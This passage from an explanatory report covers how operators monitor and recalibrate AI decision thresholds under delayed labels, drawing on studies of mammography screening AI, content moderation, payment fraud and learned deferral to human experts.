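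Records of these outcomes can also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that cancers diagnosed between screenings were missing from local databases, and had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. An operator should check how complete its outcome data are before treating a low count as a good result.

Combining late outcomes with audit results usually improves estimates, but it can make them worse. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested a correction based on audits. In one test where some labels came late and others never came, the correction removed 79% of the bias in the estimated share of positive cases caught. When every label eventually arrived, the uncorrected estimate was almost exact and the correction made it worse.

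### Learning from deferred cases

A system that learns while it runs which answers to send for review can become permanently overconfident if it relies on a plain running average of past accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at a certain level of confidence, and the system defers any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below 69%. About 8% of the time, the first five answers that experts review at that level will all be right by luck. The running average is then 100%, so the system stops deferring such answers and receives no more labels that could correct the estimate. An estimate that starts too low does get corrected, because the system keeps deferring those answers and receiving labels.

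Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by acting on a cautious lower estimate of accuracy instead of the average. Five right answers out of five are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy as low as 55%, so the system would keep deferring. At that confidence level, it would need nine right answers in a row to stop deferring. Their own rule is stricter and would require 38 in a row for a run of 100,000 questions.

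Both approaches were tested 100 times on competition mathematics with a small Qwen model. With the plain average, the extra cost compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, and tended to be highest in the runs that deferred least. The mean extra cost was 1,141, compared with 299 for the cautious rule and 115 for a less strict version. A lucky run with the plain average could therefore beat the cautious rule, but an operator can't know in advance whether a run will be lucky.

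Lykouris and Weng occasionally prioritize posts that the system can learn from, but they allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that these posts don't displace urgent reviews.

This kind of caution works only while the system is still uncertain. Saketos and colleagues' method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Once the system has enough evidence to stop deferring a type of answer, it would not detect a later drop in the model's accuracy on that type. A small random audit therefore has to continue after the learning seems complete.

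### A reset after two weeks

Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds for Google's AI on data from 2016. They saw how far a threshold can drift when they ran the AI at two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. It assessed 9,266 women's mammograms without affecting anyone's care.

| | First human reader, before reset | AI, before reset | First human reader, after reset | AI, after reset |
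|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 recall rate | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 recall rate | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10% |

After about two weeks, they raised both thresholds. They wanted the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. The first service ended up exactly two points above its human readers, but the second was still more than five points above. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data did not predict the next few weeks well.

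Those weeks provided enough data to show that the AI recalled too many women, but not enough to measure how many cancers it missed. At the study's average detection rate, screening would have found cancer in only about 29 of the 3,678 women assessed before the reset. Kelly and colleagues therefore had to use the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy.

### A change in the cases or in the model

Rerunning the software on a fixed set of old cases is the simplest way to check whether it has changed. If the scores differ, someone has altered the model or the way it receives data. If they match, the incoming cases are probably different. In London, the likely causes included newer mammography machines, human readers who had become more selective and a different mix of women. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older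 one.

The AI ranked mammograms about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. That supports moving the threshold instead of retraining the model. But the AUROC included only cancers known within three months, so it can't show whether the AI had become worse at finding cancers that people miss.

Overall figures can hide opposite problems on different equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms. The AI flagged 23.5% of those from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. The lower Philips rate would mean fewer cases to review, but the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on those machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens ones. Setting a separate threshold for each device cut the total share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.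 The AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips machines, so the problem there was the model as well as the threshold. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

Alarm precision helps distinguish two common changes on the platform. If the number of harmful posts doubles, alarms barely rise but precision almost doubles to 5.9%. If one model starts flagging more harmless posts, alarms rise and precision falls slightly. This comparison works only if reviewers judge posts as they did before, which can be checked with planted test cases.

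Changes are hardest to detect when cases look the same but their meaning has changed, as when an innocent phrase becomes code for drugs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial changes to about 590,000 payment records. Monitoring without labels detected every change that affected the payments' features, but missed every change that affected only the link between those features and fraud. Detecting that kind of change requires an audit or data on later outcomes.

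### Who should approve a new threshold

Deng proves that no record of past cases, however complete, can put an upper limit on today's error rate without an assumption about how fast the rate can change. Two platforms could have identical records up to yesterday, yet today one could decide every case correctly and the other could get every case wrong. Someone therefore has to decide how much change to allow for. Setting aside half of a 0.1% error limit for change since the audit doubles the minimum error-free audit from 2,995 cases to 5,990.

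In Deng's scheme, the people responsible for risk set the error limits and the allowance for change, while the operations team supplies the audit rate, label delay and workload limit. This division seems right, because a manager with an overfull queue has a reason to raise the threshold. U.S. Bank's alert caps showed the danger of basing review limits on staffing. Operations staff may still need to change the threshold quickly when cases surge, but the change should expire unless the people responsible for risk approve it.

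A short written record makes the decision easier to check. One of Deng's examples lists 6,643 audited payments with 85 errors, an average evidence age of 15 days and an estimated upper limit of 1.906% on the error rate, just under the permitted 2%. The system therefore approved 2,777 payments automatically and sent 490 to analysts. Later labels showed that 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent. The estimate included no allowance for change since the audit, and even a small one would have pushed it above 2%.

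For medical software, Kelly and colleagues point to predetermined change control plans, in which a developer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the developer may make and how it will test them. The targets they used to reset thresholds limited recalls and arbitrations but not missed cancers. A hospital that approves a threshold using such targets should set a date to review it again, once cancers diagnosed later are known.

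### Measures to track

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Alarm rate | Errors that both models make, which lower it |
| Alarm precision | Harmful cases that both models clear, and reviewers' own mistakes |
| Override rate | Every silent error |
| Number of automatic removals | Whether harm or wrongful removals have increased |
| Errors in a random audit | Rare errors if the sample is small, and auditors' mistakes |
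| Appeals | Harmful posts left up, and users who don't complain |
| Chargebacks and later cancers | Recent changes, and the effects of blocked payments |
| Flag rate by device or language | Missed cases where the rate is reassuringly low |
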